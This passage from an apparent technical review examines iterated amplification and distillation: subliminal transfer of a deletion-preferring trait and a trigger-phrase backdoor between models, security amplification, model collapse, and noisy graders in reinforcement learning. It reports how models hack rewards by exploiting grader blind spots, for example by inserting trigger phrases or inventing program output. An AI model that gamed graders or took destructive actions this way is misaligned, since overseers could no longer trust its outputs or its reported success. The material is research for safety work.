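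Part of this increase came from the format of the training data, which taught students to act at once without investigating. A student whose teacher had learned the same format but preferred reversible actions chose a destructive one 6.9 per cent of the time. The researchers then let the models investigate first and carried out their actions in a simulated system:

| Model | Trials in which something was permanently destroyed |
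|---|---|
| Original model | 6.4% |
| Student of the teacher that preferred reversible actions | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher that preferred deletion | 33.9% |

The last student's scores on three standard benchmarks were close to the original model's. A second model that checked the filtered plans for signs of deletion removed only one in 1,200, and the students trained on what remained were no safer. But the size of the effect was very uncertain, since three students trained the same way chose destructive actions first on 9, 38 and 60 per cent of tasks. They mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything. When a teacher had learned to delete only after a trigger phrase, its students did not pick up the habit, though the teacher had learned it less firmly.

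Other studies suggest that iterated amplification may be especially exposed to this kind of transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that traits pass much more readily between copies of the same model than between different models, and in iterated amplification X learns from answers that earlier versions of X helped to write. Rewording those answers may not remove the trait, since *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that preferences can survive faithful paraphrasing. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, in models that also process images, the effect grew stronger as students trained on more of the teacher's data. If the same is true in iterated amplification, extra labels would make the problem worse.

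Testing for the original trait may not be enough either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions before each question. In one test, 50 per cent of a student's answers named wolves when the instructions matched those used in training, but only 13 per cent did when the researchers removed them. The figure for the original model was 9 per cent.

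Dang and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so their result may not hold for full fine-tuning. Developers may be able to avoid much of the problem through their choice of training method. If they cannot, the label-noise model does not account for the danger at all, because the next model could acquire the flaw even if the noise rate η were zero.

### Security amplification

Christiano proposes security amplification as a defence against rare but dangerous inputs. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly, rather than by how often a random input does. A model that fails on one log line in a billion is not secure if an intruder can work out which line to write. Each round should multiply the difficulty of an attack. If finding a bad input takes a day at first and each round doubles the work, it will take almost three years after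 ten rounds.

He mainly had in mind meta-execution, in which no single copy of the model sees the whole input. Suppose X passes any log line that contains a certain phrase. In the amplified system, separate copies would each read one word and answer questions about it, and other copies would work out what the line meant from those answers. An intruder could still write the phrase, but no copy would read it whole, so the intruder would have to get the system to put it back together. The copies could make this harder by varying their wording at random. A model trained to imitate this system should be harder to attack than the original X, and the process could be repeated.

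Security amplification depends on several assumptions:

- The first system must already be fairly secure. If ordinary inputs often make it fail, splitting them up will not help.
- The overseer must be able to do useful work without seeing the whole input. People may be able to judge some arguments only by reading them in full.
- Every kind of attack must become harder with each round. A misleading argument might seem convincing both as a whole and at every step, however finely the system divides it, and such an argument would set a permanent limit on security.
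- Distillation must not introduce weaknesses of its own. Security amplification is meant to remove the human overseer's vulnerabilities, so developers have to deal with those that come from training separately.

Poisoned training data would violate the last assumption. If developers start every round from the same poisoned language model, every copy of X may respond to the same trigger. Splitting the input between copies helps only if the trigger is long enough to be split too.

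The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution in the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that a group of copies flexible enough to answer general questions could probably also carry out any computation. An attacker could then write an input that acts like a computer program, with each copy correctly performing one harmless-looking step. Hackers already do something similar when they take over software by stringing together fragments of its own code. He credited William Saunders with the further point that copies that see very little may also be worse at recognising an attack.

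In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that another reader's earlier comment had made him lower his goals for security amplification, though he believed the overall scheme survived in a slightly different form. He later concluded that meta-execution could not work on its own but still thought the basic approach plausible. Even a working version would be hard to verify, because testers who found no bad inputs could not tell whether such inputs were hard to find or they had searched in the wrong places.

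## Does distilling again and again remove noise or add error?

In self-distillation, a developer trains each new model on the previous model's answers, with no amplification between rounds. No overseer takes part after the first round, so any change in accuracy comes from distillation alone. Random mistakes in the original labels fade over the first few rounds. But each round also loses a little of what the model had learned correctly, and eventually that loss outweighs the gain.

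### Noise fades, and so does the signal

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) works out both effects for linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. The first model learns from labels that contain random noise. In each later round, the current model labels new examples without added noise, and a new model learns from those labels. The features outnumber the examples, so many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and training picks the set whose weights are smallest overall.

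Each model can learn only about the directions in feature space that its examples cover, and it gives the others zero weight. Noise is spread over all directions, so training on a new set of examples removes the noise in directions that set doesn't cover. The true signal survives better if it lies in a direction where examples vary a lot, because almost any sample covers that direction.

In the simplest case, one direction, the spike, varies more than the others and carries the whole signal. The expected squared error in round t is Bₜ + Vₜ, where

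Bₜ = r²s(1 − (s/(s + τ))ᵗ⁺¹)²

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁/(1 + τ) + τr²s²ᵗ⁺¹/(s + τ)²ᵗ⁺²

and V₀ = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)². The symbols in these formulas mean:

- s: the variance of the examples along the spike (it is 1 in every other direction)
- r²: the strength of the true signal
- σ²: the variance of the noise in the first labels
- τ: the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1
- t: the number of rounds after the first model

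Bₜ is the systematic error from forgetting the signal. Each model keeps a share s/(s + τ) of the signal it receives, which is 96 per cent if s is 25 and τ is 1. Vₜ is the random error. Only 1/(1 + τ) of it survives each round, or half in this case, though each new sample adds a little more. With r² and σ² both equal to 1, the errors are:

| Round | Systematic error | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
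| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

The total error follows a U-shaped curve. It is lowest in round 2, rises above its starting level soon after round 4, and eventually approaches 25, the error of a model that always outputs zero. A stronger spike delays the minimum. If s is 100, the lowest error is 0.29, in round 3.

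When the signal is spread over several directions, the weakest directions fade first. By round 4, a direction with s = 25 keeps 82 per cent of its signal, while one with s = 2 keeps 13 per cent. A feature that reveals only one rare kind of attack varies little across log lines, so repeated distillation could erase it while average accuracy is still improving.

Without a spike, there is no U-shaped curve. If there are twice as many features as examples, each round reduces the error when r² is less than 2σ² and increases it when r² is greater. Even when the error falls, it falls toward that of a model that has learned nothing. If there are at least as many examples as features, each model copies the previous one exactly, so further rounds have no effect.

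Wu and colleagues also give a method for choosing when to stop distilling without knowing the true answers. It compares each model with the original noisy labels and corrects for the first model's having been trained on them. The method assumes that the noise in those labels is random, so if the overseer is misinformed, it would count the mistakes a model has learned as correct answers.

A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10,000 new images per round, showed a similar pattern. When 40 per cent of the first labels were wrong, test error fell from 47.7 to 43.6 per cent by round two and then rose to 45.0 per cent. When 80 per cent were wrong, error kept falling through all four rounds. It might have risen in later rounds, since the theory predicts only that heavier noise delays the rise.

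### When a student beats its teacher

Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, examine a single repetition in which the student sees the same examples as its teacher. The student minimises

ξ × (loss on the teacher's predictions) + (1 − ξ) × (loss on the given labels)

With ξ = 0, the student is identical to the teacher. Raising ξ toward 1 reduces the random error and increases the systematic error.

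Suppose a penalty on large weights makes the teacher underestimate one weight by half. A student with ξ = 1 halves that estimate again, so it falls short of the true value by three quarters instead of half. The student's squared systematic error is therefore 2.25 times the teacher's, but its squared random error is a quarter of the teacher's. The student is more accurate only if noise causes more than 62.5 per cent of the teacher's squared error.

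The best ξ rises with the noise and can exceed 1, which means training the student away from the given labels. In tests on several classification datasets with 30 or 50 per cent of the labels corrupted, values above 1 worked better than values of 1 or less. Students that learned only from the teacher's predictions gained nothing when the labels were clean, and gained more as the noise increased. Das and Sanghavi also prove that, for two equally common classes with randomly flipped labels, the student is more accurate than the teacher over a range of noise rates below one half.

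### Averaging labels over similar examples

With more than two classes, self-distillation works by averaging labels, as Jeong and Chung (2024) show in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*. They consider models that train only a final layer on fixed features. Examples of the same true class resemble one another more than they resemble other examples, and all classes are equally common. Under a linear approximation, the t-th model's prediction for a training example is

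aᵗ × (its given label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (the average label in its true class) + (1 − bᵗ) × (equal probabilities for all answers)

The first model, t = 1, is the teacher. The numbers a and b lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the features and the weight penalty. Because b is larger than a, the given label loses influence faster than the class average. Eventually both lose their influence, and the predictions approach equal probabilities for every class.

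Take ten classes, symmetric noise of 60 per cent, a = 0.6 and b = 0.9. For a training example with a wrong label, the predictions are:

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 10th | 30th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true label | 13% | 20% | 23% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Probability of the wrong label it was given | 63% | 41% | 28% | 20% | 9% | 10% |

The fourth model is the first to correct the mistake. By the thirtieth, the true label is barely ahead of the others, so a small disturbance could change the answer.

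With unlimited data, the t-th model answers every training example correctly if, in each class, the right label's share exceeds every wrong label's share by more than

1/((b/a)ᵗ − 1)

With these values of a and b, that takes three models at 40 per cent noise, four at 60 per cent and six at 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, all ten labels are equally common and no number of rounds is enough.

Averaging adds error when a wrong label is the most common one in its class. If an overseer gives one class the same wrong label 60 per cent of the time, the first four models still answer correctly on the 40 per cent of examples with right labels. The fifth gets those wrong too, so the error rate in that class rises from 60 to 100 per cent.

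The formula applies to examples the models trained on. A new question has no given label for the model to unlearn, so the class average should decide the answer from the start. This may be one reason why repetition produced only small gains on test images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes:

| Symmetric noise | Teacher | 2nd model | 4th model | One student, teacher's top two answers |
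|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 52.7% | 52.0% |
| 80% | 42.7% | 44.8% | 45.3% | 47.5% |
| 85% | 35.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% |

Most of the gain from repetition came with the second model. The last column shows a method that replaces each label with the teacher's two most likely answers, equally weighted, and trains one student on them. In theory, this works whenever the right label is the most common in its class, by any margin. At the higher noise rates, the method did better than three repetitions, so how developers process the teacher's answers can matter more than how often they distil.

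### Model collapse

Fresh noise in every round has the opposite effect. Researchers call the result model collapse: models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, derive the rate for linear regression. Each model labels N new examples with d features, random noise of variance σ² enters those labels, and the next model learns from them alone. If N is at least d + 2, the expected squared error after t rounds is

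Eₜ = t × σ²d/(N − d − 1)

Every round adds an independent error of the same average size, and later rounds don't correct it. With 100 features, 1,101 examples and a noise variance of 1, each round adds 0.1 to the error. If the true signal has a strength of 1, the tenth model is no better than one that always predicts zero.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthens earlier results on averages by proving that collapse occurs in almost every individual run unless developers retain the data or increase it fast enough. *Collapse or Thrive* reports collapse in three settings, including language-model fine-tuning, when generated data replaced all the real data.

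Collapse can happen without noise if there are too few examples. Dohmatob and colleagues show that when there are half as many examples as features and the data vary equally in all directions, the models lose 50 per cent of the signal's strength after one round, 75 per cent after two and 87.5 per cent after three. If every round reuses the same examples, the loss stops at 50 per cent, because each later model can represent everything the first one learned.

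Iterated amplification has several sources of fresh noise, including H′'s slips and any randomness in X's answers. Developers could remove that randomness by having X always give its most likely answer, but H′'s slips and X's systematic errors would remain.

### Keeping the original data

The outlook improves if developers add each round's labels to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, prove that the error in a very similar regression is then

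Eₜ = E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first round's error. By round t, the new labels are only 1/t of the data, so their noise shifts the weights by 1/t as much and adds 1/t² as much squared error.

The benefit doesn't come only from having more data. If developers discard the old labels but generate a larger set each time, so that round t uses t times as many examples as the first, the error still grows without limit, though slowly. For a first-round error of 0.1:

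| Rounds | Replace, same size | Replace, growing set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same in small language models trained on children's stories. Test loss rose over the rounds when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added to them. With face images, keeping the earlier data slowed the rise in error considerably but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses tended to vanish from the generated faces.

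Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study models whose parameters are chosen to make the training data as probable as possible. If the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and some other standard conditions hold, these models stay close to the truth even as the original data become a tiny share of the total. The number of examples per round needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. Without those conditions, Barzilai and Shamir construct cases in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though all the original data are kept.

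Keeping old data limits the error, but removing the error requires new correct data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for a model that estimates the average and spread of a normal distribution. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated examples, which the model cannot tell apart. The new real examples in each round make up some share of all data collected so far, and the error shrinks to zero exactly when the sum of these shares over the rounds grows without limit.

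Any fixed proportion of real examples in the new data is enough for the error to shrink to zero over many rounds. If the batches are equal in size, the proportion can even fall toward zero, as long as it falls more slowly than 1/t in round t. With no new real examples, the expected squared error of the estimated average never exceeds twice its starting value, but it doesn't shrink to zero either.

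The error can take a very long time to reach zero, however. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error of the estimated average halves when the number of rounds doubles. If 90 per cent is generated, the number of rounds must increase about 32-fold to halve the squared error. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the distribution stayed stable throughout an experiment in which 90 per cent of each round's data were fresh.

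### What each round of amplification must add

These results do not directly apply to iterated amplification, because they concern a single fixed task. Correct labels for squares of permutations can keep X accurate on squares, which the overseer needs as subanswers, but the labels for harder questions, such as eighth powers, still depend on X.

Old errors also matter more in amplification than in the regression models. In those models, an error carries over to the next round at no more than its full size, so even a little correct data can gradually reduce it. In amplification, errors multiply by about m each round. Unless distillation removes some of them, the overseer can make them shrink only by correcting or withholding more than a share 1 − 1/m of the wrong labels, using information that did not come from X. With ten subquestions, that is more than nine tenths, so the small fixed share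 of correct information that prevents model collapse would not be enough here.

The information also has to bear on the answers that might be wrong, as the adjacency test did in the 2018 graph task. In the permutation task, correct lookups could not expose a wrong answer about a higher power. *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related limit for a recommender system that filters its own training data. Bad examples that pass the filter put a floor on the error, so later rounds may not improve the system and may even make it worse.

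Whether a label is worth keeping also depends on its source. Labels based on lookups or direct checks, like those for squares in the permutation task, can serve as a fixed reference in every later round. But if a label is based on an old version of X, it may contain that version's systematic errors, and keeping it would preserve them after X had improved. The limit of 1.64 does not cover this case because it assumes the noise is random and new in each round.

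### Choosing the number of rounds

Developers can distil more often by repeating distillation between amplification steps, and the experiments on images suggest that one or two repetitions give most of the benefit. They can also change how often they distil by choosing how much work the overseer does before each distillation.

Consider a question with 64 basic parts, which the overseer handles by repeated halving. Suppose that the starting model and the overseer make no mistakes, but each distillation adds an independent imitation error on 0.1 per cent of questions. The developer could distil after every halving or let the overseer halve the question several times first:

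| Halvings before each distillation | Rounds needed | Answers from X per label | Final failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 6 | 1 | 64 | 0.1% |

Using fewer rounds leads to fewer imitation errors, but each label then needs more answers from X and more work from the overseer. In Shin and colleagues' grid-navigation experiments, distillation did more damage than amplification, which also suggests that fewer rounds would reduce error.

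Frequent distillation may be better if the overseer makes random slips that training can average out. Suppose the overseer slips on 2 per cent of splits. A label built from 64 parts in one round depends on 63 splits, so 72 per cent of such labels would contain at least one slip, which may be too many for training to recover the right answers. If the developer instead distils after every halving and training removes the slips each time, slips would affect no more than about 2 per cent of labels in any round.

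## What changes when the overseer grades answers instead of writing them?

Christiano has argued that an overseer's mistakes matter less when the overseer grades the model's answers than when the model copies the overseer's own. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, a grader rewards each one, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. If an overseer grades on a scale from 0 to 1 and fails 1 per cent of the time, the average reward for any answer changes by at most 0.01. A terrible answer that deserves 0 gets at most 0.01 on average, and an excellent one gets at least 0.99, so a model trained on these rewards should still avoid the terrible answer. If a model instead imitates an overseer who writes a terrible answer 1 per cent of the time, it may learn to do the same.

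On this assumption, a model that maximised its average reward would never choose an answer more than about 0.01 worse than the best one available. Christiano cautioned that training may not find the maximum exactly. If the trained model still makes an occasional bad choice, the next amplification combines many such choices and can make failure common again.

### When accuracy still pays

Suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, and that the grader either accepts it, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. The model fails on a share p of questions. The grader accepts a share β of the wrong answers, called its blind spot, and rejects a share r of the right ones. The average reward is then (1 − p)(1 − r) + pβ, which equals

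β + (1 − p)(1 − β − r)

A model that is always wrong receives an average reward of β, and one that is always right receives 1 − r. Greater accuracy therefore increases the reward as long as β + r is below 1. If both are 1 per cent, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the average reward by 0.98 percentage points. The factor 1 − β − r also appears in loss correction, with η₋ and η₊ in place of β and r.

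This tolerance could greatly slow the growth of errors between rounds. Suppose the overseer relies on ten subanswers, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, and one wrong subanswer reverses the grade. About 40 per cent of grades are then wrong. If the overseer instead wrote answers with this error rate and the next model copied them, that model would get 40 per cent of questions wrong. With grades, correct answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. The difference is only a fifth of what a perfect grader would produce, but with enough training the model could in principle stop making errors. This no longer works once the error rate per subanswer reaches 6.7 per cent, because half the grades are then wrong and the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

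Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how noisy grades affect the speed of learning. They studied GRPO, a common training method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how each reward compares with the group's average. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the failure rate changes at the rate

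dp/dt = −k × (1 − β − r)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

where k is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If β + r is below 1, p falls toward zero. If β + r is exactly 1, p stays where it is, and above 1 the model learns to be wrong. Random noise therefore changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, unless β + r reaches 1. The last factor shows that learning is also very slow on questions the model almost always gets wrong. If it never gives the right answer, there is nothing to reward.

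To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly reversed some of the grades. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the test problems before training.

| Wrong answers accepted (β) | Right answers rejected (r) | 1 − β − r | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
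| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Accuracy hardly changed when β + r was 1 and collapsed when it was 1.1. The runs were too short to show whether the noisier ones would eventually have caught up. False accepts did more harm than false rejects at the same value of β + r. The formula suggests this is because, while most answers are wrong, a grader that accepts 70 per cent of them makes the rewards vary more, which increases σ. With these numbers, learning is initially about 2.3 times as slow as with a grader that rejects 70 per cent of right answers.

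Other experiments with random noise have had less consistent results. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes one in which a Qwen model reached 72.0 per cent on a set of mathematics problems when the grades for 40 per cent of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed, which the formula does not predict. In another study, random errors lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending partly on the model. That study penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. Such a penalty counteracts the reward, so a weaker reward lowers the model's final accuracy even if β + r is well below 1.

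### Wrong answers in the answer key

Many graders are programs that compare the model's answer with a reference answer. If the reference is wrong, the grader always rejects the right answer to that question and accepts a wrong one. The harm depends partly on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer, because the grader can only reward answers the model gives.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared two kinds of wrong reference. Some were strings that the model was unlikely to produce, and others were wrong answers it had just given. They also tested a remedy called online label refinement. After a few passes through the data, it finds the model's most common answer to each question and replaces the reference with that answer if two conditions hold. The answer must have been growing more common during training, and it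 must also have been the most common answer over the training history. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for a model that began at 24.8 per cent:

| Share of wrong references | Model rarely produces them | With refinement | Model produces them | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
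| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

At every noise rate, wrong references did more harm when the model could match them, and at a rate of 90 per cent they left the model less accurate than it was before training. Refinement helped in every case. When half the references were wrong, more than 90 per cent of the answers selected by refinement were right.

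The method works because training on correct references also improves the model's answers to similar questions whose references are wrong. The supporting theorem assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference. In iterated amplification, a systematic error would violate that assumption. If X usually mistakes a disguised attack for a software update, that mistake could become more common and stay the most common answer, and refinement would then make it the reference answer.

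Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong references as from correct ones. They rechecked a dataset of supposedly wrong references from earlier work and found that at least 16 per cent were right. After they removed these, a model trained only on wrong references scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on correct references, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Yet it received about 2.5 times as much reward as the model trained on correct references, because the wrong references came from its own earlier answers and were easy to match.

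Real human mistakes did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions about databases and corrected errors in 62 per cent of them. Five models were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original versions than when trained on the corrected ones.

However, random mistakes can be worse than realistic ones. The worst results in the study came from using random numbers as references, which left the model less accurate than before training. In the Python experiment, random errors could make the grader accept an answer one time and reject it the next, but a random reference is wrong every time the question comes up, so repeated attempts do not average out the error.

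Correcting the rewards for known error rates has helped mainly when those rates are the same for all questions. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, correction raised accuracy from 20.4 to 31.2 per cent when the grader rejected right answers in certain formats. With real graders, the gains in the same study were 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. When Zhu and Kang made half the reference answers wrong, a correction that used the true error rates gave no consistent improvement.

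### When the model finds the grader's mistakes

Christiano's argument depends on the overseer's failures being spread evenly over answers. Suppose instead that a grader accepts every wrong answer containing a certain phrase, and that 1 per cent of the model's wrong answers contain it. The blind spot is still 1 per cent on average, but those answers earn a reward of 1 instead of 0.01. Training makes them more common, and once the model always uses the phrase, the blind spot is 100 per cent. When a model copies labels, a misinformed overseer spoils only the questions it gets wrong, but a model trained on rewards may be able to use one successful trick on every question.

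In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on sums of decimal numbers with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly correct working, and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the model wrote what looked like a computer program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent for a perfect grader.

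The outcome depended largely on how often the model used a phrase before training and whether the answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse when they went with bad answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear.

A grader with fewer errors can do more harm. Egashira and colleagues also used a grader that accepted sums within a certain distance of the true answer. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, so the model had little left to learn from. They then made the grader stricter, so that it accepted near misses on only one side of the true answer. Final accuracy was worse, apparently because the rewards now consistently pushed the model's answers in one direction.

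False rejects were much less dangerous than false accepts. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and still learned the task, though more slowly.

Language models used as graders have weaknesses of this kind even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases fooled Llama-3-70B about 81 per cent of the time and OpenAI's o1 about 6 per cent of the time. In one training run, 94 per cent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the grader accepted. These results support Yudkowsky's claim that models trained on ratings will learn to exploit the raters' errors, at least when the errors are easy to find.

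But models don't always exploit a grader's blind spots. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs and rewarded them for passing a widely used set of tests, with about three tests per task. Other copies had to pass about 105 tests per task. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang checked in the main experiment had real bugs. Yet the two groups' accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training.

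The bugs differed from task to task, and the models had made the same kinds of mistake before training. A gap in one task's tests probably gave the models no trick that worked on other tasks. The result may not hold for more capable models or longer training, since these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps.

Occasional access to a perfect grader can limit the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect grader at every tenth training step mostly prevented the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the phrase that fooled the ordinary grader and learned to combine it with correct working. Using trusted grades for half the training steps would probably be impractical in iterated amplification.

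### Over-optimisation over several rounds

For tasks without an answer key, developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use it as the grader. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the predicted reward typically keeps rising throughout training, while the true quality of the answers rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

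*Chasing the Tail* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to errors in grading the highest-scoring answers. As training proceeds, the model gives more of these answers, so a grader that is accurate on average may be wrong about the answers it now has to grade.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a separate "gold" reward model to measure how much of the apparent improvement was real. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in predicted reward had no matching gain in quality by that measure. The models' bad habits depended on the grader. One grader favoured confident details, and in at least 97 per cent of tests, models trained on it invented facts about things that do not exist. Another favoured displays of diligence, and models trained on it learned to deflect factual questions.

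Developers can collect new human judgments on the trained model's answers, update the reward model and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this cycle with a gold reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting every round from the original model was the most robust approach, but it limited how far training could go.

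*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a less favourable result for reward models that learn only from numerical scores. After each update, the reward model agreed with the expert again, but the model it graded over-optimised again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more robust.

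In these experiments, each round brought new judgments from a source outside the model. In iterated amplification, the overseer relies partly on X when making new judgments, so X's systematic errors can also affect the grades meant to correct them. In an extreme case, a model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Gupta and Joshi describe one such run, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

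### Blind spots and the error floor

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a similar problem in systems designed to save money. A cheap model, the student, answers every question, and a stronger model checks the answers. If the checker accepts an answer, the user receives it. Otherwise, a stronger model writes a replacement, which goes to the user and is also used to train the student. The paper uses mathematics problems with known answers, which are hidden from the checker, to measure how many mistakes the checker misses.

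With the same checker, the blind spot β grew from 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, and was about the same among the largest students. Larger students made fewer but more convincing mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for another grader, which caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones.

A larger blind spot lets more wrong answers through unless the student's failure rate falls enough to offset it. If a student fails on 60 per cent of questions and the checker misses 12 per cent of those failures (β = 0.12), wrong answers get through on 7 per cent of questions. If a better student fails on only 20 per cent but β is 0.55, they get through on 11 per cent. The better student makes the system worse in this example, but would improve it if β or its failure rate were low enough.

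A stronger checker reduced the blind spot but also rejected more right answers. On harder problems, β fell from 0.42 with the cheap checker to about 0.05 with the stronger one. The stronger checker rejected 46 per cent of answers when only 39 per cent were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15 per cent of the right ones. These mistaken rejections raise costs in a system meant to save money, because each requires an expensive replacement. They would matter less in training, where the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers would still be about 80 per cent as large as with a perfect grader.

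Rajput and colleagues then ran the full loop with a student of 7 billion parameters. The checker measured an error rate of about 3 per cent in the answers users received, and this rate stayed nearly constant from round to round. The true error rate ranged from 14 to 32 per cent. A student that received no further training stayed near 13 per cent, so the loop was making the system worse.

**The predicted floor.** Even a loop that improved the student might never remove all its errors. Let p₀ and β₀ be the student's failure rate and the checker's blind spot at the start. The checker catches mistakes on a share p₀(1 − β₀) of questions, and the student can learn from their corrections. It misses mistakes on the other p₀β₀, so these never lead to a correction. If training removes only the errors that the checker catches, the error that reaches users settles at

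p₀β₀

Rajput and colleagues write q for the failure rate, so the floor in their paper is q₀β₀. With a failure rate of 20 per cent and a blind spot of 0.5, the floor is 10 per cent.

Learning from the caught mistakes may also fix some missed ones. Suppose that each percentage point of caught error that training removes also removes g points of missed error. The floor then falls to

p₀β₀ − g × p₀(1 − β₀)

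as long as this is not negative. In a simulation with ten possible answers, p₀ was 43.8 per cent and β₀ was 0.764, which predicts a floor of 33.4 per cent without this effect. The error settled at 24.9 per cent, which implies that g was about 0.83. The checker put the error at 4.6 per cent. When the student also trained on its own accepted answers, including the wrong ones, the error settled at 29.6 per cent. With a perfect checker it fell to zero.

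The floor has not been demonstrated with real language models, because Rajput and colleagues never got the loop to improve a student. Training on the corrections made the students worse with every teacher they tried, and some collapsed completely, apparently because the examples' unfamiliar style disrupted the format of their answers. The real-model results also come from one training run per setting, so the path from 14 to 32 per cent might differ in another run.

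The simulation cannot resolve the question either, because its checker had a fixed blind spot that the corrections never covered, which made a lasting error almost certain. In a real system, the blind spot would move as the student changed. However, the measurements of β for students of different sizes involved no training, so they do not depend on the loop working.

### Filtering synthetic data

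Instead of using grades as rewards, developers can have a model generate answers, discard the ones the grader rejects and train the next model on the rest. If a share p of the original answers is wrong, the noise rate after filtering is

η = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)(1 − r))

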